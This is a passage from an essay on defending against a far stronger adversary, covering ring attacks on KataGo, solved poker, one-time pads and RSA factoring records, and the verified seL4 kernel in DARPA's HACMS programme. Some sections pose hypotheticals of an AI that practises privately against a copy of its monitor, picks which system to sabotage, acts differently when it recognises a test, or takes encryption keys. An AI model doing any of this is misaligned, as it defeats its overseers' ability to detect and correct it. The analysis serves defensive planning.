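In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired versions, which brought its win rate back up to 47 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The retrained attacker still used rings of stones, but in a slightly different way.

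*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others by training attackers against each repaired program.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | original | 32 | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
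| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new trick, no ring | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
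| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | newly trained | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The repairs helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, from FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, reports that the attacker that won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The newly trained attacker in the second-to-last row won 4 percent at 4,096 visits. But none of the repaired programs was as hard to fool as a person. A human can easily explain to a novice how to defend against all of these ring attacks.

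The most systematic repair took nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers. But rings differ in size, in the shape of the group inside, and in how the fight around them goes, and what KataGo learned about some rings did not carry over reliably to others.

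Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test one explanation for the flaw. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails when the group is large and forms a ring. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The one they trained played at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play causes the flaw, since a program that plays only itself may never have to learn about rings.

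No later system is known to have fixed this weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both kinds of network and cut what they call the attack probability from 70 to 24 percent. But they measured this on 24 recorded games by the original attacker, and KataGo's repaired versions also did well against old attacks before losing to new ones. KataGo switched to transformers in August 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers.

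### Why this helps defenders less than it seems

The Go results seem encouraging for anyone who expects to face a superintelligence, because the weaker side beat an opponent whose skill was far beyond human, and a person could learn how to do it. At the very least, they show that a superhuman AI can still make stupid mistakes.

But the attackers practised under conditions that a real adversary would not offer, since it may allow only one attempt. Like the people who learned to beat Leela at chess odds, they could lose as often as they needed against an opponent that never changed, and the researchers could also run its network on any position they liked. Wang and colleagues knew from the start that KataGo had weak spots, because nobody can play a game as complex as Go perfectly, but they did not know where those weak spots were.

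Their transfer experiments give some idea of how well an attack works against an opponent it has not practiced on. They matched the attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, with two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. That is far better than a beginner could expect, but the attacker still lost about nineteen games in twenty. Pelrine did better because he understood the idea and could adapt it, and he beat Leela Zero without computer help. But he had learned the idea from an attacker that had already played a million games.

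An adversary that can learn from a defeat is also harder to beat a second time. In the nine rounds of attack and repair, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as teaching KataGo to resist them. Although the repairs failed against new attacks, they reliably stopped the old ones.

AI developers can meet some of these conditions. They have copies of their own systems, can freeze them, and can run as many tests as their resources allow before giving a system the means to do anything important. This is one of the better arguments for attacking one's own AI early. The argument is weaker if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if the tests differ too much from the situation that matters.

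The advantage can also go to the AI. If a company guards an AI with a fixed monitoring program, and the AI can obtain a copy or something similar, the monitor is in KataGo's position. The AI can then practise against the copy without the company seeing its failed attempts.

### A guarantee against every opponent

KataGo's developers could test it only against opponents that somebody had built. For some games, people can compute how well a strategy would do against the best possible opponent, even if nobody has built or imagined that opponent.

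The mathematician John von Neumann laid the foundation for this in 1928 with the minimax theorem. It covers two-player games in which each player has a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. In every such game, each player can guarantee a certain average result, whatever the opponent does, by choosing among the options at random in the right proportions. The best average one player can guarantee is also the lowest the other can hold that player to, and this number is called the value of the game.

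In symbols, let A_ij be the first player's winnings when the first player picks option i and the second picks option j. Let x_i and y_j be the probabilities with which they pick those options. Then

max_x min_y Σ x_i A_ij y_j = min_y max_x Σ x_i A_ij y_j = v,

where the sums run over all pairs of options and v is the value. On the left, the first player settles on the probabilities x, and the second player sees them and picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player has to commit first. Because the two sides are equal, a player loses nothing by announcing the right probabilities in advance, as long as each actual choice stays secret until it is made.

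In rock-paper-scissors, the unbeatable strategy is to choose each throw at random with probability ⅓. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the player's average against rock is ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0. The average is also zero against paper and scissors, and therefore against any mixture or pattern of throws. Even an opponent who knew everything about the player's psychology could not average better than zero, provided the player really was choosing with something like a die. In a game with no hidden information or simultaneous moves, such as tic-tac-toe, a memorised list of correct replies works without randomness.

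Go has a perfect strategy too, but nobody knows what it is. There are about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any computer to work through. Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently did not.

### Poker with almost nothing left to exploit

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share up to five face-up cards. The rules fix the size of each bet and limit the number of raises. It is the smallest form of poker that people play seriously. In 2015, Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved the game.

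A player knows their own cards and the betting so far, but not the opponent's cards, so a strategy has to be the same in every situation that looks the same to the player. According to course slides from Swarthmore College, this game has 1.38 × 10^13 sets of indistinguishable situations. Before the Alberta group solved the full game, researchers had shrunk it by grouping hands of similar strength, and the largest version they had solved had 3.8 × 10^10 sets.

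The poker program Cepheus started with only the rules and played both sides. After each round, it computed its regret for each option at each decision point, meaning how much better that option would have done than its current mix of options. It then chose options in proportion to their accumulated regret. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors throws rock and loses to paper. Scissors would have scored 1 instead of −1, for a regret of 2, and paper would have scored 0, for a regret of 1. Next time, the player throws scissors with probability ⅔ and paper with probability ⅓. Over many rounds, the average of these mixes approaches ⅓ for each throw.

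In poker, the calculation must also weight each decision by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead to it. The group's version, CFR+, reset negative regret totals to zero, so an option that had looked bad could quickly come back into use. It ran for 68 days on 4,800 processor cores.

To see how close the result was to perfect, the group calculated its exploitability, which is the amount that a strategy loses to an opponent who knows it completely and plays the best possible reply. A general formula appears in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026):

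e(π) = (1/|N|) Σ_i [ max u_i(π'_i, π_−i) − u_i(π) ].

Here π lists everyone's strategies, N is the set of players, and u_i is player i's average winnings. The maximum is over all strategies π'_i that player i could switch to while the others keep theirs. So e(π) is the most a player could gain by switching, averaged over the players. It is zero exactly when nobody could gain anything, which is called a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock loses 1 per round to the best reply, while one who picks each move at random with equal probability loses nothing on average.

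Cepheus was exploitable for 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, meaning that a perfect opponent would win that much from it on average. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand, so if it is 10 dollars, Cepheus would lose about one cent a hand. A player who always folded would lose 0.75 big blinds per hand, about 760 times as much. Polaris, an Alberta program that beat professionals in 2008, turned out to be exploitable for roughly a quarter of a big bet per hand, hundreds of times as much as Cepheus. Like KataGo, it had a large weakness that the strong humans it beat had not found.

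The group called the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime is too short to show the remaining flaw reliably. Someone who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games. A perfect opponent would expect to win about a thousandth of a big blind per game from Cepheus, or about 60,000 big blinds in total. If luck typically swings a single game by 5 big blinds, it would typically swing the total by around 39,000. The slides from Swarthmore College give about a 5 percent chance that Cepheus would still be ahead at the end.

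The Alberta group did the heavy computation for Cepheus before the first hand. During play, the program looks up the probabilities for its situation and picks an action at random according to them. It does not have to identify the opponent, detect bluffs or predict new tactics. The strategy would do just as well against an opponent who had read all of it, whereas KataGo's attackers needed access to a copy of the program. Only Cepheus's private cards and next random choice have to stay secret, much as only the key has to stay secret in a good cipher.

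Even a perfect strategy may guarantee only a poor result. The dealer has an advantage of about 0.1 big blinds per hand, so the other player loses that much on average against a perfect dealer, however well they play. In ordinary play the players take turns dealing, so the advantage evens out. In a conflict where one side starts from a bad position, a perfect strategy secures only the best result available from that position.

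### What the guarantee needs

As with tic-tac-toe, the guarantee holds only while the opponent is confined to the known rules, and even a small rule change can break it. If a win with rock scores double, a player who throws each option a third of the time loses an average of ⅓ of a point per round to someone who always throws rock. The safe proportions become a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors.

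Attackers can also change the rules by removing legal moves. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), researchers trained agents on small poker variants and other games, then let an adversary remove some of the agents' moves. The agents did badly, and more training did not help. Among the poker variants, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2-fold in a game with 50 states to 4.8-fold in one with 5,531. These agents were already imperfect, but a perfect strategy would have the same problem if it relied on a move that was no longer available.

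Real conflicts nearly always break this condition. Nobody has a complete list of what an AI connected to the internet could do, let alone of what it could persuade people to do. Real conflicts are also too large to compute. Go breaks only the size condition, and that was enough to leave KataGo with a serious weakness.

The other two conditions are that there are two players and that their interests are strictly opposed. When these conditions fail, a player can still treat everyone else as a single enemy and compute what can be secured against all of them together, but this may be very little. If three people vote on whose dollar to take, any two can rob the third, whatever the third does. A real conflict would involve many people, companies and AIs, and some of them might change sides. Their interests would also partly overlap, since most of them would lose from a war. A government that planned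 only for the worst case would give up the benefits of bargaining.

Smaller problems within a conflict sometimes meet all the conditions. Suppose an AI could sabotage either of two systems, causing 3 million dollars of damage in system A or 1 million in system B, and its overseers have time to inspect only one. If they always inspect A, the AI attacks B and does 1 million dollars of damage. If they toss a coin, it attacks A and does 1.5 million on average. If they inspect A three-quarters of the time, the average damage is 750,000 dollars whichever system it attacks, and even a far more intelligent AI could not do better. This assumes that an inspection always finds the sabotage, that the overseers have the damage figures right, that the AI cannot learn in advance which system they will inspect, and that there is no third system it could attack.

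## Encryption: secrets protected by proof and secrets protected by difficulty

Cryptographers have long planned for opponents stronger than themselves. They usually assume that the attacker knows a system's full design but not its key, has recorded every message sent through it, and has far more computing power than its users. Cryptographers can prove for a few systems that no attacker will read the message. Most systems in daily use have no such proof, and the evidence for their security is that nobody is known to have broken them in many years.

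### The one-time pad

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the four-bit message 1011. When they last met, they tossed a coin four times and each wrote down the results as a key, 0110. Alice compares the message and the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

| | |
|---|---|
| Message | 1 0 1 1 |
| Key | 0 1 1 0 |
| Ciphertext | 1 1 0 1 |

Bob applies the same rule to the ciphertext and the key and gets 1011 back.

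An eavesdropper sees only 1101. If the message was 1011, the key was 0110. If the message was 0000, the key was 1101, and if it was 1111, the key was 0010. Each of the sixteen possible messages fits the ciphertext with exactly one key, and the coin made all sixteen keys equally likely. So the probability of seeing ciphertext c is the same whatever the message m was,

P(c | m) = 1/16 for every m, and therefore P(m | c) = P(m).

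The eavesdropper still believes exactly what she believed before. If she thought 1011 was 70 percent likely, she still thinks so. Trying every key only gives her a list of all sixteen possible messages.

In 1949, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published the general proof that the one-time pad has information-theoretic security, meaning that its protection holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or skill. The futility argument is false for a properly used pad, because even a superintelligence could learn nothing about the message's content from the ciphertext.

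Shannon also proved that this protection requires a key that is at least as long as the message and is never reused. A three-bit key has only eight possible values, so a given ciphertext could have come from at most eight of the sixteen messages, and the eavesdropper can rule out the rest.

How much this matters depends on the use. Two embassies could exchange a one-terabyte drive of random bits, which would cover a megabyte of text a day for about 2,700 years, but only about 18 days of continuous video at five megabits a second. An online shopper has no practical way to collect a pad from the shop first.

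The pad also doesn't hide that Alice wrote to Bob, when she wrote, or how long the message was. It doesn't stop tampering either, since anyone who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. To let Bob detect tampering, Alice can add a short code computed from the message and some more secret random bits, which uses up more key. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter showed in 1981 how to do this so that even an attacker with unlimited computing power has only a small, known probability of forging a message.

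### How American codebreakers read Soviet pads

Suppose Alice uses the key 0110 again, for the message 0010. The new ciphertext is 0100. If the eavesdropper compares the two ciphertexts by Alice's rule, the key cancels out and she gets 1001, the same result as comparing the two messages. Only 16 of the 256 possible pairs of messages give that result, and with long messages in a human language, nearly all the remaining pairs are gibberish.

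Something like this happened to the Soviet Union. In early 1942, with the German army near Moscow, the makers of its one-time pads printed tens of thousands of pages twice. American codebreakers started work on Soviet cables in 1943 and soon found signs of the duplication. In a project later called Venona, they read at least part of some 3,000 messages, which helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on atomic bomb secrets. The work took years because Soviet clerks had put the text through a codebook before adding the pad.

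The codebreakers' success is consistent with Shannon's theorem, which assumes a random key that only the two parties have and that they use once. The printers broke the last condition by duplicating pad pages. Cables whose pad pages had not been duplicated stayed unreadable, although they came from the same offices. Venona is both encouraging and worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on a proof. The mathematics held for decades against very good opponents, but an overworked printing office undermined the encryption by making duplicates that it probably thought did no harm.

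A subtler failure is to have a computer generate the pad from a short secret number. The pad may look random, but an attacker could in principle try every possible number. The proof no longer applies, and the protection depends on how hard that search is.

### Trying every key

Designers of most encryption accept that weakness to keep the keys short. Their systems have computational security, meaning they hold only while some mathematical problem remains too hard to solve. Modern systems usually combine two kinds of cipher. A symmetric cipher such as AES scrambles the data with a key of 128 or 256 bits that both sides share. The two sides can agree on that key without meeting by using public-key cryptography, in which anybody can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can open it.

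A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try them all. That is about 11 trillion years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A billion such machines would need about 11,000 years to try every key, and on average would find the right one in half that time.

For 256 bits there is a physical argument too. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, this is 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. Suppose, very generously, that a computer pays it only once for each key. Then

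2^256 × 2.9 × 10^−23 ≈ 3.3 × 10^54 joules.

Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would yield about 1.8 × 10^47 joules, so the search would use up nearly 19 million Suns. Searching for a 128-bit key would take only as much energy as a large power station produces in four months. Engineering limits therefore protect a 128-bit key from exhaustive search, while a 256-bit key comes much closer to being protected by physics.

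Even this protection has loopholes. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy, though nobody knows how to build one on a useful scale. A quantum computer could search 2^256 keys in roughly 2^128 steps, the square root of the number of keys. Mathematicians have proved that it cannot do much better if the only way to learn anything about a key is to try it.

### Shortcuts

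The energy argument also assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying keys one by one, and nobody has proved this for any cipher in common use. A large number of keys doesn't rule out a better method. Newspaper puzzles that replace each letter with another have 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. A computer trying a billion a second would need almost 13 billion years to try them all, yet people solve these puzzles quickly by hand because some letters are more common than others.

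RSA, the most famous public-key system, can be attacked through a publicly known shortcut, factoring. Its public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a few seconds, and recovering 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes longer. The difference becomes enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long, but the best factoring method is still far faster than trying every divisor. *New RSA number factored*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, rates an 862-bit RSA key as only about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. The imaginary machine above would try every 74-bit key in about five hours.

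RSA users allow for the known shortcut by choosing longer keys, but they cannot do the same for one that nobody has found yet. Beliefs about which problems are hard sometimes turn out to be false. Many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Computer-checked proofs refuted it in October 2026. Less than a day later, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, used part of the same technique to prove a new upper limit on the time needed for factoring. For every whole number k, one algorithm finds the smallest prime factor of an n-bit number in at most C_k × 2^(n/k) steps, where C_k is a constant that depends on k.

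This does not threaten RSA in practice. The constants may be astronomically large, and existing methods appear to slow down less as the numbers grow. But it is a reason to be cautious about relying on what experts find plausible.

### RSA in September 2026

In 1991 the company RSA published a list of numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. The record for the largest number factored has stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, puts the work at the equivalent of roughly 2,700 years on one processor core, divided among tens of thousands of machines.

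On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of the 862-bit number RSA-260. Writing the next day in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Hall quotes a member of the team that set the previous record in 2020, who expected factoring RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as that record. Hall doubted that AI had been involved, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, credits Cognition's coding agent, Devin.

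The second record came on 19 September, when Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the help of Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years on the kind of chip that is also used to train AI models. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both primes, so anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. The primes end in 919 and 489, and the product of those endings, 449,391, has the same last three digits as RSA-896.

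In both cases the agents adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the subject, calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break". That seems right, and it makes the remaining margin possible to estimate. The running time of the best published method grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to factor. By this formula a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard as RSA-896, or some 900 GPU-years, which a large company could afford. Weis himself warned that many organisations with data centres could now break such keys. A 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896. That is about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years for a million GPUs.

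Google DeepMind's agents went somewhat further in November. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to attack 1024-bit RSA with fewer resources. Keys of 2048 bits or more stayed secure.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that researchers at each company had found flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, according to the statement, "have always existed". They are shortcuts of some sort, so estimates based on the speed of known methods of attack may not account for them.

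The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which breaks codes and protects American government systems, advised the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum schemes are public-key schemes designed to resist quantum computers, which could factor large numbers quickly if anyone built one big enough.

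Some weeks earlier, the NSA had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The claim comes from a New York Times article based on people familiar with the matter, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it, and the next day's joint statement did not mention a pause.

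*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article reposted on LessWrong by interstice (2026), traces the affair to the summer. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked for a pause, and it is unclear whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

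Nobody has officially named the affected schemes. The NSA's announcement refers to "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The joint statement says that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, do not have these weaknesses. It also distinguishes the weaknesses from papers Anthropic had just published on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum schemes.

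The most direct hint comes from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice, which covers "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", the two main families of public-key systems. He was advising people on what to replace, not saying that both are broken, and Faisal's article says that 2048-bit RSA was not. Still, the official remedy is to replace public-key schemes, so the problem is probably in those schemes and not in symmetric ciphers such as AES.

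The authorities called for immediate action, but EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports a separate joint statement that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The two positions are compatible because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the current encryption in z years, some of the data is exposed whenever x + y > z. A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs two years to change systems is already late if attackers will be able to break its current encryption in 21 years.

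Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

### Whether to keep looking for weaknesses

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing down. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) was published the day before the joint statement, which cites her in support of continuing. She wants companies to be careful about disclosing discoveries but not to make fewer of them. She argues that nobody can assume a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that people should trust a cryptosystem because it has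 withstood serious attack rather than because nobody has attacked it. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses.

KataGo's flaw supports her view, because it existed before anybody trained an attacker, and its developers could not have started to repair it without knowing about it. But a written discovery is easier to steal than to make again, which reportedly worried the intelligence officials. Looking for weaknesses helps defenders only if they replace the weak systems before an enemy steals or reproduces the result.

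Much therefore depends on how fast people can change systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the episode has led people to judge readiness more by the ability to change algorithms quickly than by faith in any one algorithm. A browser can switch with a software update. But the NSA warns that some devices check their built-in software with algorithms that are difficult or impossible to change after purchase, so their owners may have to replace the hardware.

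### What to trust against a better mathematician

This suggests placing the most trust in proofs that assume nothing about what is hard to compute, which cover the one-time pad and Wegman and Carter's codes. The only remaining concern is whether people use these methods correctly, for example without printing the same pad twice.

The next category is encryption that relies, with a wide safety margin, on assumptions many people have long tried to break. Suppose an AI finds a shortcut that cuts the computation needed for an attack by a factor of a billion, or about 30 bits of security. Cryptographers commonly rate 2048-bit RSA at 112 bits, so it would drop to 82, and a machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need about two months to break it. A 128-bit key would drop to 98 bits and hold for about 10,000 years. A 256-bit key would drop to 226 bits and remain far beyond the machine's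 reach.

A margin does not protect against a complete break, however. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a scheme that had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition, in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. A long record of failed attacks is mostly evidence about the attackers' abilities, so it was never strong evidence that a scheme would withstand a much better mathematician. The December findings show that AI can already find weaknesses that people outside the secret services had apparently missed.

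This makes the present migration slightly awkward, since it replaces old assumptions with newer ones. Goldwasser describes one of Anthropic's lattice results as a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any system in use, but people have had less time to look for attacks on the newer assumptions. A sensible precaution is to derive each key from both an old scheme and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

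Keeping a design secret comes last among these protections. The makers of the Mifare Classic, a chip used in millions of travel cards, kept its cipher secret for over a decade. Then researchers photographed the circuits under a microscope, worked out the cipher, and found it weak. Secrecy can delay an adversary, which is why the laboratories are withholding their methods now, but it becomes less useful as the adversary gets better at guessing and investigating.

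### The people and machines that hold the keys

Even perfect encryption protects a message only from when Alice encrypts it until Bob decrypts it. At each end, a person and a machine have to read the message, and the machine's software may have a flaw. An adversary who cannot break the cipher can also bribe Bob, trick him, or persuade him that handing over the key is right. Bostrom had the same worry about disconnected networks.

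Cryptography can help a little by dividing the key. To split the key 0110 between two people, Alice tosses a coin four times and gives the first person the result, say 1010. She then combines 1010 with the key to get 1100, which she gives to the second person. Either share alone is as uninformative as a one-time pad's ciphertext, so no amount of intelligence can recover the key from it. The adversary now has to win over two people, and we have no proof of how hard that is.

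Encryption can keep an AI inside a company from reading files such as the plans for monitoring it, provided that the AI lacks the key and the files are decrypted only on machines it cannot reach. But a company that lets an AI run its servers has often also given it the keys, or an easy way to get them. In that case, the AI may not need to persuade anyone to reveal them, and longer keys give no extra protection.

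## A helicopter computer with mathematically verified software

The computers that hold encryption keys, like most others, run software with exploitable flaws. In 2012 the American military research agency DARPA began paying researchers to find out whether mathematical proof could keep such flaws out of real vehicles. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), ran until 2017 and also paid professional attackers, known as the Red Team, to try to break what the researchers built. The larger of its two test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

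### Six weeks with the source code

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the programme, set out the rules in *The HACMS program*. The Red Team had the design documents and all the source code, much as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything except the key. It could not touch the vehicles, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The Red Team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. It took control of a small quadcopter in flight and shut out the rightful operator. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that by 2013 the attackers could also have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere they liked.

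The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer keeps it in the air, while the mission computer talks to the ground station, runs the camera and passes orders to the flight computer. The original mission software was one large program running on Linux, with no strong internal walls. Boeing's engineers, most of whom had no training in formal proof, rebuilt it in stages:

1. They moved the whole program into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on top of seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof. This step added no security by itself.
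2. They split the program into compartments with a few narrow links between them.
3. They rewrote the most sensitive parts, such as encryption and mission management, as small separate programs in a language that rules out many common mistakes.

The camera software stayed on Linux, in its own compartment, and the designers assumed it was still full of flaws. It had no direct link to the flight computer and could only send data to a trusted program, which checked what it received.

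For the next round, the researchers gave the Red Team full administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. After another six weeks, the attackers had not broken out of the compartment or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

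In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a course around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked its mission computer from the camera and from a device plugged in during maintenance. Some subsystems failed, but the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA (2025) says two test pilots were on board and treats their presence as a sign of how confident the team had become.

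The attackers' own report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some were in radio communications, which the programme had largely ruled out of scope. Others arose because non-expert engineers thought a tool guaranteed more than it did. These findings are a good reason not to call the quadcopter's software "unhackable", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* did after outsiders at the hacker conference DEF CON failed to break it.

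On its own, six weeks of failure by a human team would also be weak evidence about a superintelligence. But the reason the Red Team failed to leave its compartment does not depend on how skilled the attackers were.

### What the proof says

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls which program runs, which memory each program may use and which programs may exchange data, so a flaw in it can give one program control of everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the functions that need complete control of the machine. It has about 10,000 lines of code in the programming language C.

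A program on seL4 can act on an object only through a capability, a record of the object and the actions permitted on it. The kernel stores these records itself, so programs cannot forge them.

The developers also wrote a specification, a mathematical description of what the kernel should do. Their main theorem says that for every program u,

behaviours(C code running u) ⊆ behaviours(specification running u).

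The proof shows that the real kernel never does anything the specification doesn't allow. For example, one line of the specification, in simplified form, requires the kernel either to switch to a program that is ready to run or to sit idle. The C code that makes this choice efficiently runs to hundreds of lines, and the proof shows that it never picks a program that isn't ready. The proof doesn't show that the code chooses well, since a kernel that always sat idle would also satisfy that line of the specification.

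The developers also proved security theorems. A program cannot change data without permission (integrity), and it cannot read or otherwise learn about another program's data without permission (confidentiality). They also proved that no program gains more authority than the system's access policy gives it.

These proofs cover attacks that nobody has imagined, because they are built from statements about single steps. A typical statement has the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the code C runs, then Q is true afterwards. Let P be the statement that the camera program has no permission to write to the navigation program's memory and has not changed that memory. If every request that the camera program can make to the kernel leaves P true, then any sequence of requests also leaves it true, however long or clever. The provers had to examine every kind of request, but they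 did not have to predict how an attacker would combine them.

The phrase "for every program u" therefore matters a great deal to the futility argument, because the theorem applies equally whether the program is a faulty camera driver, the Red Team's best work or a superintelligence.

### What the proof cost

Fisher and colleagues say the proof is about 480,000 lines long, nearly fifty for each line of code. The software Isabelle/HOL checked every step. By their count, designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven more, and the team spent another nine on its tools and methods.

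Klein and colleagues count 18 person-years for all the seL4 proofs, including those about security. Design and coding took another two, for a total of 20, compared with six for a similar kernel without any proof. That is a modest amount of work for something so important, but it does not scale well. Linux has over 30 million lines of code, and at the same rate per line a proof would take more than 60,000 person-years.

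HACMS got round this by proving very little. The existing proofs of seL4 applied to each new vehicle, and Klein and colleagues say the extra proof work for a suitable system takes person-weeks. The Linux compartment needed no proof because nothing important depended on it working correctly. Speed fell only slightly. Sending a message between programs took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 on an unverified kernel.

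### Patching

Makers of ordinary software rely mostly on patches. Someone finds a flaw, the maker writes a fix, and the owners install it, which can be slow and very expensive. After two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway in 2015, the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

A patch fixes one flaw and leaves the others. Suppose a program has 50 unknown flaws and an attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding each. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 percent. If the defenders find and fix half of them first, this falls to 40 percent. Against an attacker with a 20 percent chance of finding each flaw, the same work lowers the risk only from almost 100 percent to 99.6 percent. Patching is therefore useful between opponents of similar ability, but becomes less useful as the attacker's advantage grows.

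A proof removes every flaw of a certain kind at once. The seL4 developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found the verified code breaking its specification. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

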